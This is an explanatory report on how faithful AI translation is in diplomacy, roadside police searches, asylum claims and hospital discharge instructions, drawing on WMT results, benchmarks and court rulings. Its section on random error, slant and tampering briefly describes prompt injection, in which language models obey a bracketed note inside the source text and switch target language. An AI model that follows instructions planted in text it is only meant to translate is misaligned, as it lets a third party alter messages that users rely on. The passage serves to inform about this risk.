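# How faithful is AI translation in diplomacy, crises and other high-stakes settings?

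## How AI translation works and how it loses meaning

AI translation is the automatic translation of text or speech by a neural network, a program trained on large amounts of data rather than built from hand-written rules. Police officers, asylum officials, hospitals, broadcasters and international organisations now use it, often with people whose language they cannot read or speak. The source text is the original message, and the target text is its translation. Faithfulness is the degree to which the target text keeps the meaning of the source text, without additions, omissions or changes in force. Fluency is how naturally the target text reads, whether or not it is faithful. Current systems are very fluent, which makes their mistakes hard to see. Even a critical error, one that could change a decision or cause harm, can appear in a sentence that reads well.

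### Writing a translation word by word

A translation model writes the target text from left to right, one word at a time. (Strictly, it writes fragments of words, but nothing below depends on that.) At each position the model computes a probability for every word it could write next. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

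Here $x$ is the source text, $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ of the target text, and $y_{<t}$ is the words the model has already written. The system picks a word, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next position. The same formula describes both older models built specifically for translation and large language models, the general systems behind chatbots. A language model receives the source text with an instruction to translate it. Language models have largely replaced the older models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all the teams that entered the 2025 shared evaluation of WMT, the field's annual Conference on Machine Translation, built on a language model.

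Each prediction draws on the source text and on the words already written, and a little algebra separates the two:

$$\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \log \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The first term on the right measures how well a word follows the words before it, regardless of the source text, which is roughly fluency. The second measures how far the source text raises or lowers the word's chances. When the source is clear, the second term mostly determines which word is chosen. When the source is rare, garbled or ambiguous, that term shrinks towards zero and the choice depends on fluency, so the translation reads naturally but no longer reflects the original. Some critical errors are especially likely to arise this way. For example, "we regard" and "we do not regard" are both good English, so the fluency term barely separates them, and getting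 the "not" right depends entirely on the source term.

An invented example shows how earlier words in a translation affect later ones. A source text announces a "strike" by workers, and its next sentence mentions "those taking part". Suppose the target language has separate words for a workers' strike and a military strike, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After the workers' word, "participants" follows with probability 0.85. After the military word, "attackers" becomes the most likely choice, at 0.6. The correct pair of words has a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, and the pair with both mistakes has 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the second case, the reader sees two sentences that fit together, which is usually a sign of competent translation, even though both are wrong.

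If the system picks words at random according to these probabilities, about four runs in ten begin with the wrong kind of strike. An undated post by the GDELT Project, *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism*, describes this kind of instability, with a word changing from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons" between runs. The post gives no test or count, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Always choosing the most likely word removes most of the variation, but where the wrong word is the most likely, the system will tend to produce it every time.

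*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 hard examples that contributors wrote to defeat current systems. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although the source includes "men's". When Zouhar and colleagues also gave models the contributors' notes on what to watch for in each example, the average share of examples passed rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some of those notes give the answer away, which inflates the increase, but it still suggests that the models could mostly write the right sentence and had missed the difficulty.

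Newer systems often produce several translations and choose among them. For WMT's 2026 evaluation, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models compare candidates in pairs and vote. Voting should catch a mistake that appears in one candidate, but it is weaker against mistakes that several share. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used automatic scorers to pick the best of up to 26 translations for each of 3,277 documents. In about 145 cases the chosen translation was in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Choosing the candidate that agreed most with the others cut that number by only about half.

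### From speech to speech

Most AI interpretation, the automatic translation of speech as someone speaks, runs in three steps. Speech recognition transcribes the audio, a translation model translates the transcript, and speech synthesis reads the translation aloud. Each step receives only the output of the step before. If background noise causes the recogniser to write "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", the model translates "fifty" and the artificial voice pronounces it as clearly as it would have pronounced the right number. The synthesised speech doesn't include the background noise, which might have warned a human listener of a mistake.

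Live speech adds time pressure, so a system may start translating a sentence before it hears the "not". In Japanese, negation attaches to the verb at the end of the sentence, and German *nicht* often comes late too. If the system has already translated the sentence as a positive statement, it can revise a subtitle on screen but has to correct a spoken translation aloud.

In WMT's 2025 machine translation evaluation, teams received short video clips with automatic transcripts, and raters judged the translations against the video. Speech scored lowest overall. From English into Estonian, the best system averaged 71.0 out of 100 on speech and 83.0 on news, and the organisers had chosen difficult material for both. Kocmi and colleagues think transcription errors are the likely reason for the low speech scores.

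Some models translate directly from audio instead of a transcript, but even these don't always preserve tone of voice. In one recording from Zouhar and colleagues, a German speaker sarcastically praises how well someone has done something. Two such models, Voxtral Small and Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated the remark as sincere praise.

### One warning, altered seven ways

The following diplomatic warning is invented, and so are its places:

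> We do not regard the exercise near Port Velin as an attack. If your ships come within 12 miles of the port after Friday, our forces may fire on them.

The table gives seven versions that a recipient might get instead, in English for convenience.

| Type of error | What the recipient reads | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "If your ships come within 12 miles of the port, our forces may fire on them." | The delay until Friday disappears, and ships already near the port seem to be in danger now. |
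| Lost negation | "We regard the exercise near Port Velin as an attack." | A reassurance becomes an accusation. |
| Wrong number | "If your ships come within 2 miles of the port…" | A captain five miles out feels safe and is well inside the zone. |
| Wrong name | "…the exercise near Port Velsk…" | The warning protects a different port. |
| Changed pronoun | "If their ships come within 12 miles…" | The threat seems to concern a third country. |
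| Changed modal verb | "…our forces will fire on them." | A possibility becomes a commitment. |
| Addition | "…our forces may fire on them without further warning." | The recipient expects no signal before the shooting. |

All seven are fluent, and most differ from the original by a word or two. The lost negation, the "will" and the added phrase make the message more hostile. The wrong number and the changed pronoun make a real threat easy to miss, and it isn't obvious which kind of error is worse.

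Milder versions of these errors appear in actual output. Zouhar and colleagues record a Czech sentence that opens with *Frnk*, a word for a sudden whoosh, which the model Gemma 4 translated into Dutch as a person called Frank. Every system they tried turned one Yoruba statement into a question. They also include an old Latin oracle that can mean either that a soldier will come home or that he will die in the war. Most models, translating it into German, added commas that make it mean he will return. Diplomats sometimes choose vague wording on purpose, and a translation that picks one meaning changes the message, even if it reads better.

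Automatic scoring programs catch some of these changes better than others. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested programs that grade a translation by comparing it with a human one, the reference. They planted errors in the references, for example by removing a "not" or replacing the name of a little-known painter with Pablo Picasso's, and checked whether the grade fell as it should. The two most reliable programs raised the grade in 4% and 7% of cases with a flipped negation, and in 23% and 27% of cases with a swapped name. These are not rates of missed translation errors, because the errors were planted in the references and not in the translation systems' output, but they suggest that the programs detect changed names less reliably than flipped negations.

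### Random error, slant and tampering

The "may" that became "will" could have come about in three ways, and the altered sentence alone does not reveal which.

Random errors don't consistently push the meaning in one direction. Across many messages, the system writes "will" for "may" in some places and "might" for "will" in others. These errors may roughly cancel out on average, but a single one can still mislead the reader of an important message.

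Slant is a consistent bias, for example towards milder wording or one side's place names. Each translation may look defensible on its own, and running the system again tends to reproduce the bias. People can detect it only by comparing many source texts with their translations, as researchers have begun to do with political text.

Somebody who controls the translation model, its instructions or the channel can deliberately tamper with messages. They may change just one in ten thousand, so the system could still pass every general test of quality. Somebody could also tamper with a translation through the source text, because language models sometimes follow instructions in text they are supposed to translate. *Last Translation Benchmark* includes an English example that begins with a bracketed note claiming that the target language should be Japanese, when the actual task is to translate the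 whole passage, including the note, into French. Most of the language models followed the note and wrote Japanese, while Google Translate translated the note. The example is harmless and only a handful in the collection are like it, but someone could use the same method to do harm.

### The checking problem

To judge whether a translation is faithful, someone has to understand both the source text and the translation. In the exchanges that matter most for this report, often nobody does, because the sender can read only the original and the recipient can read only the translation. The recipient can judge its fluency, which is where current systems are strongest. The sender has only the reply to go on, and that has been translated too.

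Readers miss translation errors mostly because they lack one of the texts or can't read one of the languages. Kim and colleagues showed native speakers a source text with a clean and a corrupted translation, without marking which was which. The native speakers preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest a tie. Errors that a scoring program rates highly can be obvious to a person who can read the translation against its source. Back-translation and automatic quality estimation are attempts to help people who can't make that comparison.

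### What human raters found in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence on overall quality comes from WMT, where people who know both languages rate many systems' translations of the same new texts. For most languages in 2025, WMT's raters read passages of about 100 words, marked each error as minor or major, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Claims that machines translate as well as humans predate the current systems, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) noted in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that some earlier claims had rested on poor human evaluation.

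Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. Human translations, which professional agencies had supplied, did so for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The picture varies a great deal by language, as these results from Kocmi and colleagues show:

| From English into | Best AI system | Human translation | Minor / major errors per passage, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
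| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | 2.0 / 1.6 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | 1.8 / 0.9 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | 2.7 / 1.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 3.2 / 1.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 | 1.3 / 0.4 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.2 / 1.2 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because each language had its own raters. The error counts include weak systems, so they overstate how many errors the best systems make. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya, the output was largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. The human translation's very low score casts doubt on that whole row.

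The human raters were also fallible. When all the raters for a language scored the same passages, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and it was only 0.23 for Chinese. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian ratings found made-up words that no rater had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Automatic scores did worse. They ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well down the list in several. Its developers had trained it using similar automatic scores, which may explain the gap.

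For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all the entries instead of using automatic scores to remove the weaker ones. Kanojia and colleagues analysed the resulting ratings. Raters marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and judged 49.1% of the errors major. Human translation from scratch came first this time, although only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis had any human translations. The texts and languages had changed since 2025, so the result doesn't mean that machines got worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

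*Last Translation Benchmark* gives a harsher view by design, because contributors could submit an example only if most of the systems they tried failed on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, passed between 37% and 44% of the examples in the evaluation set, depending on which AI model applied the pass rules. When AI models scored the same translations for overall quality without those rules, their average scores ranged from 72 to 95 out of 100.

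A high average can hide very poor translations. If 98 passages score 92 and two score zero, the average is still just over 90. The 2026 ratings of the set that Kanojia and colleagues had assembled from several models show a similar pattern. Half the news passages scored 90 or better, but 7.7% scored below 50, as did 29.7% of the speech passages. The ratings also can't be used to count critical failures such as lost negations, because "major" covers many kinds of mistake and the field for the type of error is empty in all 561,481 entries in the 2026 data.

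The samples were also small, with about 200 passages rated per system for each language pair in 2025. Even if raters had found no critical errors in 200 passages, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if errors occur independently, a negotiating text of 50 passages has slightly more than a 50% chance of containing at least one.

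## Police searches and asylum claims

Some of the most detailed public evidence of machine translation failing comes from drug cases in the United States. If police use a translation app to ask a driver for permission to search and then find drugs, the driver's lawyer can argue that the driver never agreed. A judge then studies the recording and hears testimony from the officer and sometimes from interpreters.

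The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search. Consent is an exception, but the government has to prove the consent was voluntary. If the government fails, the judge can suppress the evidence, which means prosecutors can't use it.

### A question on a Kansas highway

*United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a ruling of the US District Court for the District of Kansas, concerns a traffic stop at about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017. Trooper Ryan Wolting pulled over Omar Cruz-Zamora, whose car had a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora knew very little English and Wolting knew no Spanish, so Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on the patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered aloud.

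Wolting gave Cruz-Zamora a warning, said "Adios", and then asked if he could ask a few more questions. Cruz-Zamora mentioned that he had $7,700 in his car. Wolting testified that he then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. Wolting said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

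Google Translate turned "Can I search the car?" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The English verb "search" covers both looking for a thing and looking through a place. *Buscar* means to look for something, so the Spanish sentence means "Can I look for the car?" The usual verb for a police search of a vehicle is *registrar*. Wolting could have pasted the Spanish back into Google Translate, which at the time of the hearing returned "Can I find the car?"

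Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had transcribed and translated the recording from the patrol car's camera, said that a Spanish speaker wouldn't ask to search a car in those words and that Cruz-Zamora would have had to guess what the question meant. Sara Gardner, who reviewed the recording, counted nine times when he said he didn't understand. At one point he seemed to be repeating a question about his licence, and it came out as "Do you have a driver for the license?" Gardner also said that Google Translate gives only literal translations and can't take context into account. That was too strong even in 2018, because Google had begun moving to neural translation two years earlier, but a single typed question gives even a good system little context.

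The camera recorded the men's voices, but nobody kept the questions Wolting typed or the Spanish that appeared on the screen. In the transcript, Cruz-Zamora says "it is in front of the car because I'm going to look for it". Wolting asks if he understands, and Cruz-Zamora says no. After more typing, he says, "Ah, okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." His remark about looking for something would fit a question that used *buscar*, although the judge didn't draw that inference.

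Judge Carlos Murguia ruled that the government hadn't proved consent that was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Cruz-Zamora had stood by the road during the search without objecting, but he testified that he hadn't known he had a choice. Murguia did not accept his obedience as consent.

Prosecutors also argued that Wolting had acted in good faith. US courts sometimes admit evidence from an illegal search on that ground, ordinarily when the officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake, and prosecutors said the mistake here was Google's. They added that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't tell if a translation is accurate, whether it comes from an app or a live interpreter. That is a fair point, because Wolting was a one-language reader, someone who can read the source text or the target text but not both, and having an interpreter would not have changed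 that.

Murguia suppressed the drugs. He thought it might be reasonable for an officer to use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had more reliable options. The point about other options is the weakest part of his reasoning, because Wolting had testified that he didn't know a live interpreter was available to him.

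### Other roadside searches

In a Pennsylvania case, the trooper's own English was part of the problem. Judge Dubow (2021), in *Commonwealth v. Carmenates*, describes a stop in December 2018 at which Trooper Jeremy Hoy and the driver, Vismani Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth and took turns speaking into Google Translate. If either man paused in mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and began translating. It left many of Carmenates's answers untranslated and turned a long one into nonsense that included "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". (There really was a large toy bear in the car, on top of the luggage.)

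Hoy then asked through the app if he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said "sí" and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a different bag and gestured to him to open it, and eventually found about 39 pounds of marijuana. The state's Superior Court criticised Hoy for choosing "see" over a more precise word such as "search", and for not offering the Spanish consent form in his car. Even a faithful translation of "see" would have kept the ambiguity. It also counted against the police that Hoy had kept Carmenates standing in the cold without a jacket, still had his licence and never told him that he could refuse. In 2020 a smaller panel of the same court had accepted the consent, but the court withdrew that decision, and nine judges reheard the case and upheld the suppression of the evidence.

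In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania considered a search request made through Google Translate during a stop in February 2020. The app had already translated Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza's statement that her boyfriend drove a truck as "My boyfriend is a trailer". Corporal Mark Conrad then said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The app used *registrar*, which seems to be the right verb for "search", but an FBI linguist translated its Spanish sentence as "I like to search the car". If the linguist was right, the app had turned a polite request into a statement. Ramirez-Mendoza said "uh-huh" and nodded. She later testified that she thought he was telling her he liked to check cars.

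Prosecutors didn't call the linguist as a witness, and Chief Judge Matthew Brann refused to assume without evidence that *registrar* means "to search". He ruled that there was no consent. An app might work well in general, he wrote, but "it need only fail once". He also pointed out that Conrad had a drug-sniffing dog in his car and hadn't used it. The ruling on consent didn't help Ramirez-Mendoza, because she had shown Conrad false identification, which together with other signs of drug trafficking gave him enough reason to search the car without her agreement.

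Other courts have accepted consent obtained through an app. In *United States v. Salas Antuna* (Texas, 2017), the court accepted "buscar", the same verb that failed in Kansas. According to *Grosdidier on Using Google Translate to Obtain Search Consents*, a trooper first asked in English if he could look and search, pointing to his eyes and then to the trunk, and the driver opened it. The trooper found nothing. He then used Google Translate to produce "¿Puedo buscar?", asked it twice with the same gesture, and got a "sí" each time. The judge called the Spanish imprecise but admitted the evidence. In *United States v. Mendez-Bernal* (Georgia, 2020), a certified translation of the recorded conversation indicated that the driver had agreed.

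In the most recent of these rulings, *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025), a federal appeals court upheld a search in which a Kentucky trooper had typed questions into Google Translate and shown the driver the Spanish. The driver answered in English, and nodded when asked for permission to search. The trooper testified that he used direct language, and that in his experience people who misunderstood a translation were obviously confused. The defence offered screenshots in which Google Translate turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register". Judge Griffin replied that nothing suggested this had happened at the roadside, and that a driver who thought the trooper wanted to register his car would have looked puzzled.

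If the word in those screenshots was *registrar*, it wasn't a mistranslation, because the verb means both "to register" and "to search". Judges, too, can know only one of the two languages. One court had refused to assume that *registrar* meant "search", and another discussed what was probably the same word as a possible error.

| Case | Request in translation | Driver's response | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
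| *Cruz-Zamora*, Kansas, 2018 | *Buscar* | "Yeah… go", after repeated confusion | Rejected |
| *Carmenates*, Pennsylvania, 2021 | To "see" the luggage | "Sí", then followed gestures | Rejected |
| *Ramirez-Mendoza*, Pennsylvania, 2021 | *Registrar*, apparently as a statement | "Uh-huh" and a nod | Rejected, but search upheld on other grounds |
| *Salas Antuna*, Texas, 2017 | *Buscar* | "Sí", having opened the trunk when asked in English | Accepted |
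| *Mendez-Bernal*, Georgia, 2020 | Phone app, wording not given | Agreement, according to a certified translation | Accepted |
| *Ceja-Torres*, Kentucky, 2025 | Typed question, Spanish wording not given | A nod, after answering other questions in English | Accepted |

The Spanish wording doesn't explain the split, since a court in Kansas rejected consent to a search requested with *buscar* and one in Texas accepted it. Judges gave more weight to whether the driver had behaved like someone who understood. When nobody could say what the app had produced, Judge Brann wanted proof that the translation was accurate, while Judge Griffin wanted evidence that it was inaccurate. That difference can decide a case if nobody has saved the Spanish text. Appeal judges also defer to the trial judge on facts, which helps explain why one appeals court upheld a finding of confusion in *Carmenates* and another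 upheld a finding of understanding in *Ceja-Torres*.

A driver's behaviour is a weak test of translation, though. An officer can notice garbled Spanish because the driver frowns or asks what it means, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning may cause no visible confusion. Ramirez-Mendoza nodded, but someone who mistook a request for an order might nod too.

These records can't show how often such misunderstandings happen. A search that finds nothing rarely leads to a suppression hearing, so innocent drivers who misunderstood the question usually don't appear in the case law.

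### "I" becomes "we"

A translation error can make an asylum applicant appear to be lying. Officials compare the applicant's statements in interviews with the application, and may take a contradiction as a sign that the applicant invented the story.

The best-known example comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). Uma Mirkhail of Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators who help migrants, told the news site about a Pashto-speaking woman whose case she had worked on in 2020. The woman had said in her first interviews that she experienced a particular event alone, but her written statement in English seemed to say that others were with her. A US court rejected her claim over the discrepancy. Mirkhail found in the documents that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

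Later accounts differ on the details. In May 2023 an unnamed translator told PBS News Hour about a "recent" case with the same error and result, but said the translation was from Dari, Afghanistan's other main language (*Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers*, 2023). Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* places the rejection of at least one Afghan refugee "in the past year". Another of the group's posts, *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, describes an affidavit in which a machine changed every "I" to "we", and suggests that the woman eventually won. There may have been two cases, or one whose details changed in the retelling.

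According to the reports, Mirkhail read the papers and found the error. They don't name the tool, quote the Pashto sentence, or include the statement or the decision. It is also unclear who ran the translation. Asylum seekers in the United States generally have to submit their own statements in English, so the applicant's side may have introduced the error. US immigration courts require translators to sign a certificate that they are competent and that the translation is accurate. If that rule applied here, either somebody certified the text without checking it properly or the court accepted it without a valid certificate.

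### Names, months and the 40% figure

The reports of names being translated as months come from a September 2023 article in Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which also reported complaints about wrong time frames. Translators who work with asylum seekers described the errors, but the article includes no case documents. Such a mistake would be easy to make in Afghan papers, because Asad is both a common man's name and a month in the Afghan solar calendar, running from late July to late August. Translators also have to convert the years, since the calendar numbers them differently and its year 1400 began in March 2021.

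Respond Crisis Translation says that an asylum seeker used the Spanish phrase *mi jefe* for an abusive father, that a machine translated it as "my boss", and that officials at first refused the claim. *Jefe* normally means "boss" but can mean "father" in colloquial Mexican Spanish. The difference could matter a great deal in law, because abuse by a parent and abuse by an employer may support different grounds for asylum. But as in the pronoun case, the account comes from the group that helped the applicant.

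Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond Crisis Translation's Afghan team, told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions for refugees to be incorrect if people relied on machines. Context later reported 40% as the share of past Afghan cases that had run into problems. The figure can't serve as an error rate, because the first version was a personal forecast and neither version comes with a sample of cases or a method of counting.

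Respond Crisis Translation offers human translation and campaigns against relying on machines, so it has a stake in this argument. It also sees papers that hardly anyone else does, and the errors it describes are plausible, since mistaken pronouns and names also appear in controlled tests. But translators and lawyers tend to see cases after something has gone wrong, so their reports can't show how many machine-translated applications went through without trouble.

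### What border and asylum agencies use

Rest of World had difficulty determining how common machine translation is in the US immigration system. It identified large translation companies that hold government contracts and advertise machine translation, but the agencies may not have bought that service.

The evidence is firmer for several tools. A student report from Princeton University, *Apple's New AirPods Can Translate in Real Time. Human Interpreters Are Worried* (2025), describes a US Citizenship and Immigration Services manual that ProPublica published in 2019. The agency handles many asylum applications, and its manual instructs officers to paste social media posts in other languages into Google Translate, click the button and "review results". An officer who can't read the original can review only the English, and relying on a translation this way had already led to an arrest in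 2017 over a mistranslated greeting. In 2021 Customs and Border Protection, which runs the border crossings, created a translation app for its officers to use with people entering the country.

The border agency's CBP One app for migrants offered English, Spanish and, in some cases, Haitian Creole. Leila Lorenzo of Respond Crisis Translation told PBS News Hour that the group had received reports of machine mistranslations in the Creole version.

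Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people, has a mobile translation app too. According to GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*, the agency's 2026 budget includes $1.4 million in new money for the app's AI. ICE also uses AI to translate material from emails and phones. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees all three agencies, decided that this use didn't affect people's rights because a human reviews the output. The protection this review gives depends on whether the reviewer reads the original language. Just Security also predicts that officers will use ICE's translation app to explain rights and deadlines, and someone who misses a deadline may lose a right.

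These tools haven't fully replaced professional interpreters. ICE (2025) reports that in the year to September 2024 it spent $4.5 million on professional interpretation, translation and transcription, and its detention and deportation staff used the professional telephone interpreting line 13% more than the year before.

In February 2023 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, began sending long questionnaires to asylum seekers from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Libya, Syria and Yemen, in the hope of deciding many claims without a full interview. Applicants had to answer in English, and the Home Office suggested online translation tools to those who needed help. An applicant who used one might submit an account of their persecution that they couldn't read, and an interviewer could later hold them to it.

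*Women's challenges and gender inequality implications*, a study of this process, points out that many women lacked the digital access to use even machine translation. Some had to depend on their partners or on people nearby who were willing to help. A woman whose partner was abusive might therefore have had to describe the abuse through him.

### New detention rules in 2026

ICE's revised detention standards took effect on 16 June 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE published revised National Detention Standards that strip employment rights of detainees* (2026). They allow detention centres to use AI translation for "noncritical communication" and informal interactions with detainees. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports in *ICE says relaxed detention standards reduce the burden on contractors* (2026) that this can include exchanging information at intake,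 when a detainee first arrives.

Common Dreams' *ICE's New Immigration Detention Center Guidelines Make Them Even More Dangerous*, an opinion piece, quotes more of the wording. Non-critical messages are those of "moderate importance, urgency, or significance", and staff may use AI to read and answer a detainee's grievance in another language if it concerns basic issues. The Kansas trooper knew what he was going to ask before he chose how to translate it, but detention staff can't tell whether a grievance is basic until they understand it. A handwritten page in Pashto might be about a missing blanket or an assault. If staff use AI to find out, they have already trusted it with what may be a critical message, and a bad translation could make a report of an assault look like a complaint about a blanket.

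The previous standards required detention centres to provide interpretation and translation in every part of detention, including intake and disciplinary proceedings. Homer Venters, an expert on health care in prisons, told the Atlanta newspaper that the new version could reduce access to language help by removing requirements for in-person and telephone interpretation. ICE said it was streamlining its rules. However, the new version specifies that detainees don't pay for interpretation or translation, which Global Refuge welcomes in *DHS updated detention standards fall short while funding increases* (2026).

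### Human interpreters make mistakes too

An app's errors matter less if the alternative is just as bad, and human translation in these settings is far from perfect. In the Kansas case, the two professionals disagreed over the word "cómo", which Cruz-Zamora said just before the alleged consent. Garcia translated it as "how", but Gardner testified that it could also mean "what" or "what do you mean". The difference matters because he might have been asking how to do something, whereas "what do you mean" would clearly show that he didn't understand.

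Courts have also dealt with consent forms that people translated badly. Brann cited a 2002 Tennessee case in which the police form had so many mistakes in Spanish that the judge found it nonsensical. In 2011 the court that later decided *Ceja-Torres* upheld consent to search a home even though the form had the wrong Spanish word for "search". Brann still treated an accurately translated form that the driver reads and signs as the best option when no interpreter is available. A bilingual person can check a form once and the police can reuse it, whereas an app produces a new translation at every stop.

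Human interpreters can also struggle with asylum claims. The Princeton report describes how Bruno Verduzco, a Mexican volunteer, interpreted by phone for a woman who had fled the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group. Colombians have their own words for the group and its crimes, and Verduzco had to look some of them up while she was speaking. A mistake could have made her lose her case. Mary Chicorelli, a Philadelphia lawyer in the same report, uses Google Translate to confirm appointments with clients but doubts that AI can handle preparation for an asylum interview. Murguia made a similar distinction between asking a driver's name and asking for consent. These examples don't show whether interpreters or current AI systems make more critical errors in asylum interviews. Researchers would need to compare both on the same recordings to find out.

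Interpreters are hard to find for some languages. Becker (2026) cites a legal aid project in South Texas, which said about 10% of the people it worked with spoke Indigenous languages, and an Arizona immigration lawyer, who estimated 10 to 15% of cases. Machine translation may not fill that gap, because it learns from digitised text, and most languages have far less of it than English or Spanish.

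A human interpreter can ask an applicant what a word means, and a lawyer can later question the interpreter about the translation. A lawyer can't question an app, but an app can save every message in both languages exactly as it appeared. If anyone had saved the exchange in Kansas, Murguia would have known what Wolting typed, what Cruz-Zamora read and which question Cruz-Zamora was answering when he said "Go. Yes."

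## Hospital instructions and medical conversations

Medical researchers have measured how often machine translation goes wrong, which can't be measured from the court and asylum records. They take a fixed set of texts, translate all of them and count the errors. Most of the texts are discharge instructions, the written advice on medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs that patients take home from hospital. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), and many of them go home with instructions in English.

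### Google Translate in 2019 and 2021

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested Google Translate on 100 sets of instructions (647 sentences) that emergency department staff had typed for particular patients. Bilingual translators translated the Spanish and Chinese output back into English, and two clinicians compared it with the originals. The clinicians judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate. They thought 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. For sentences about medication, the harm figures rose to 6% and 16%.

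One of the worst errors came from the verb "hold". A patient was supposed to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In American hospitals, to hold a medicine means to stop taking it for now. The Chinese translation meant "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor", and the Spanish one also used a verb meaning "keep". Outside hospitals, "hold" usually means something like "keep", so a system that has learned mostly from everyday text will tend to translate it that way. The clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening. The patient would have kept taking a drug that the doctor wanted stopped, and would have had no reason to ask about it because the sentence made sense.

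Other errors began in the English text that clinicians typed. One wrote "low back stain" instead of "strain", and Google Translate rendered "stain" as "patch" in Spanish and "spot" in Chinese. The abbreviation "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. Spelling and grammar mistakes were the only feature that independently predicted inaccurate translation in both languages. English readers correct such mistakes without noticing, which may be why clinicians don't fix them before translating.

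*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 common instructions in seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers who didn't work in health care or as interpreters judged the translations by explaining in English what each one meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of the 400 judgements. The rate was highest for Spanish (94%), followed by Tagalog (90%), Korean (82.5%), Chinese (82%), Vietnamese (77.5%), Farsi (67.5%) and Armenian (55%). Only two volunteers judged the Armenian translations, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%.

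The Armenian translation of one instruction recommended an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. A Chinese translation told a patient with too much of the blood thinner Coumadin in their system to stop taking soybean. This error may have arisen because Coumadin is named after coumarin, a chemical whose Chinese name contains the character for "bean". The soybean error is probably more dangerous than the missile error, which no patient would act on, because a patient who believed it could keep taking the blood thinner and bleed.

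### Newer systems, real instructions

Two members of the 2019 team later repeated the exercise with a language model. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, gave emergency department instructions to ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate, and both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Chinese, that is a clear rise from 81%, although the instructions were different. According to the review *Beyond translation*, accuracy was lower for Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets. Russian has plenty of digitised text, so the amount of training material can't be the only reason some languages are harder to translate than others.

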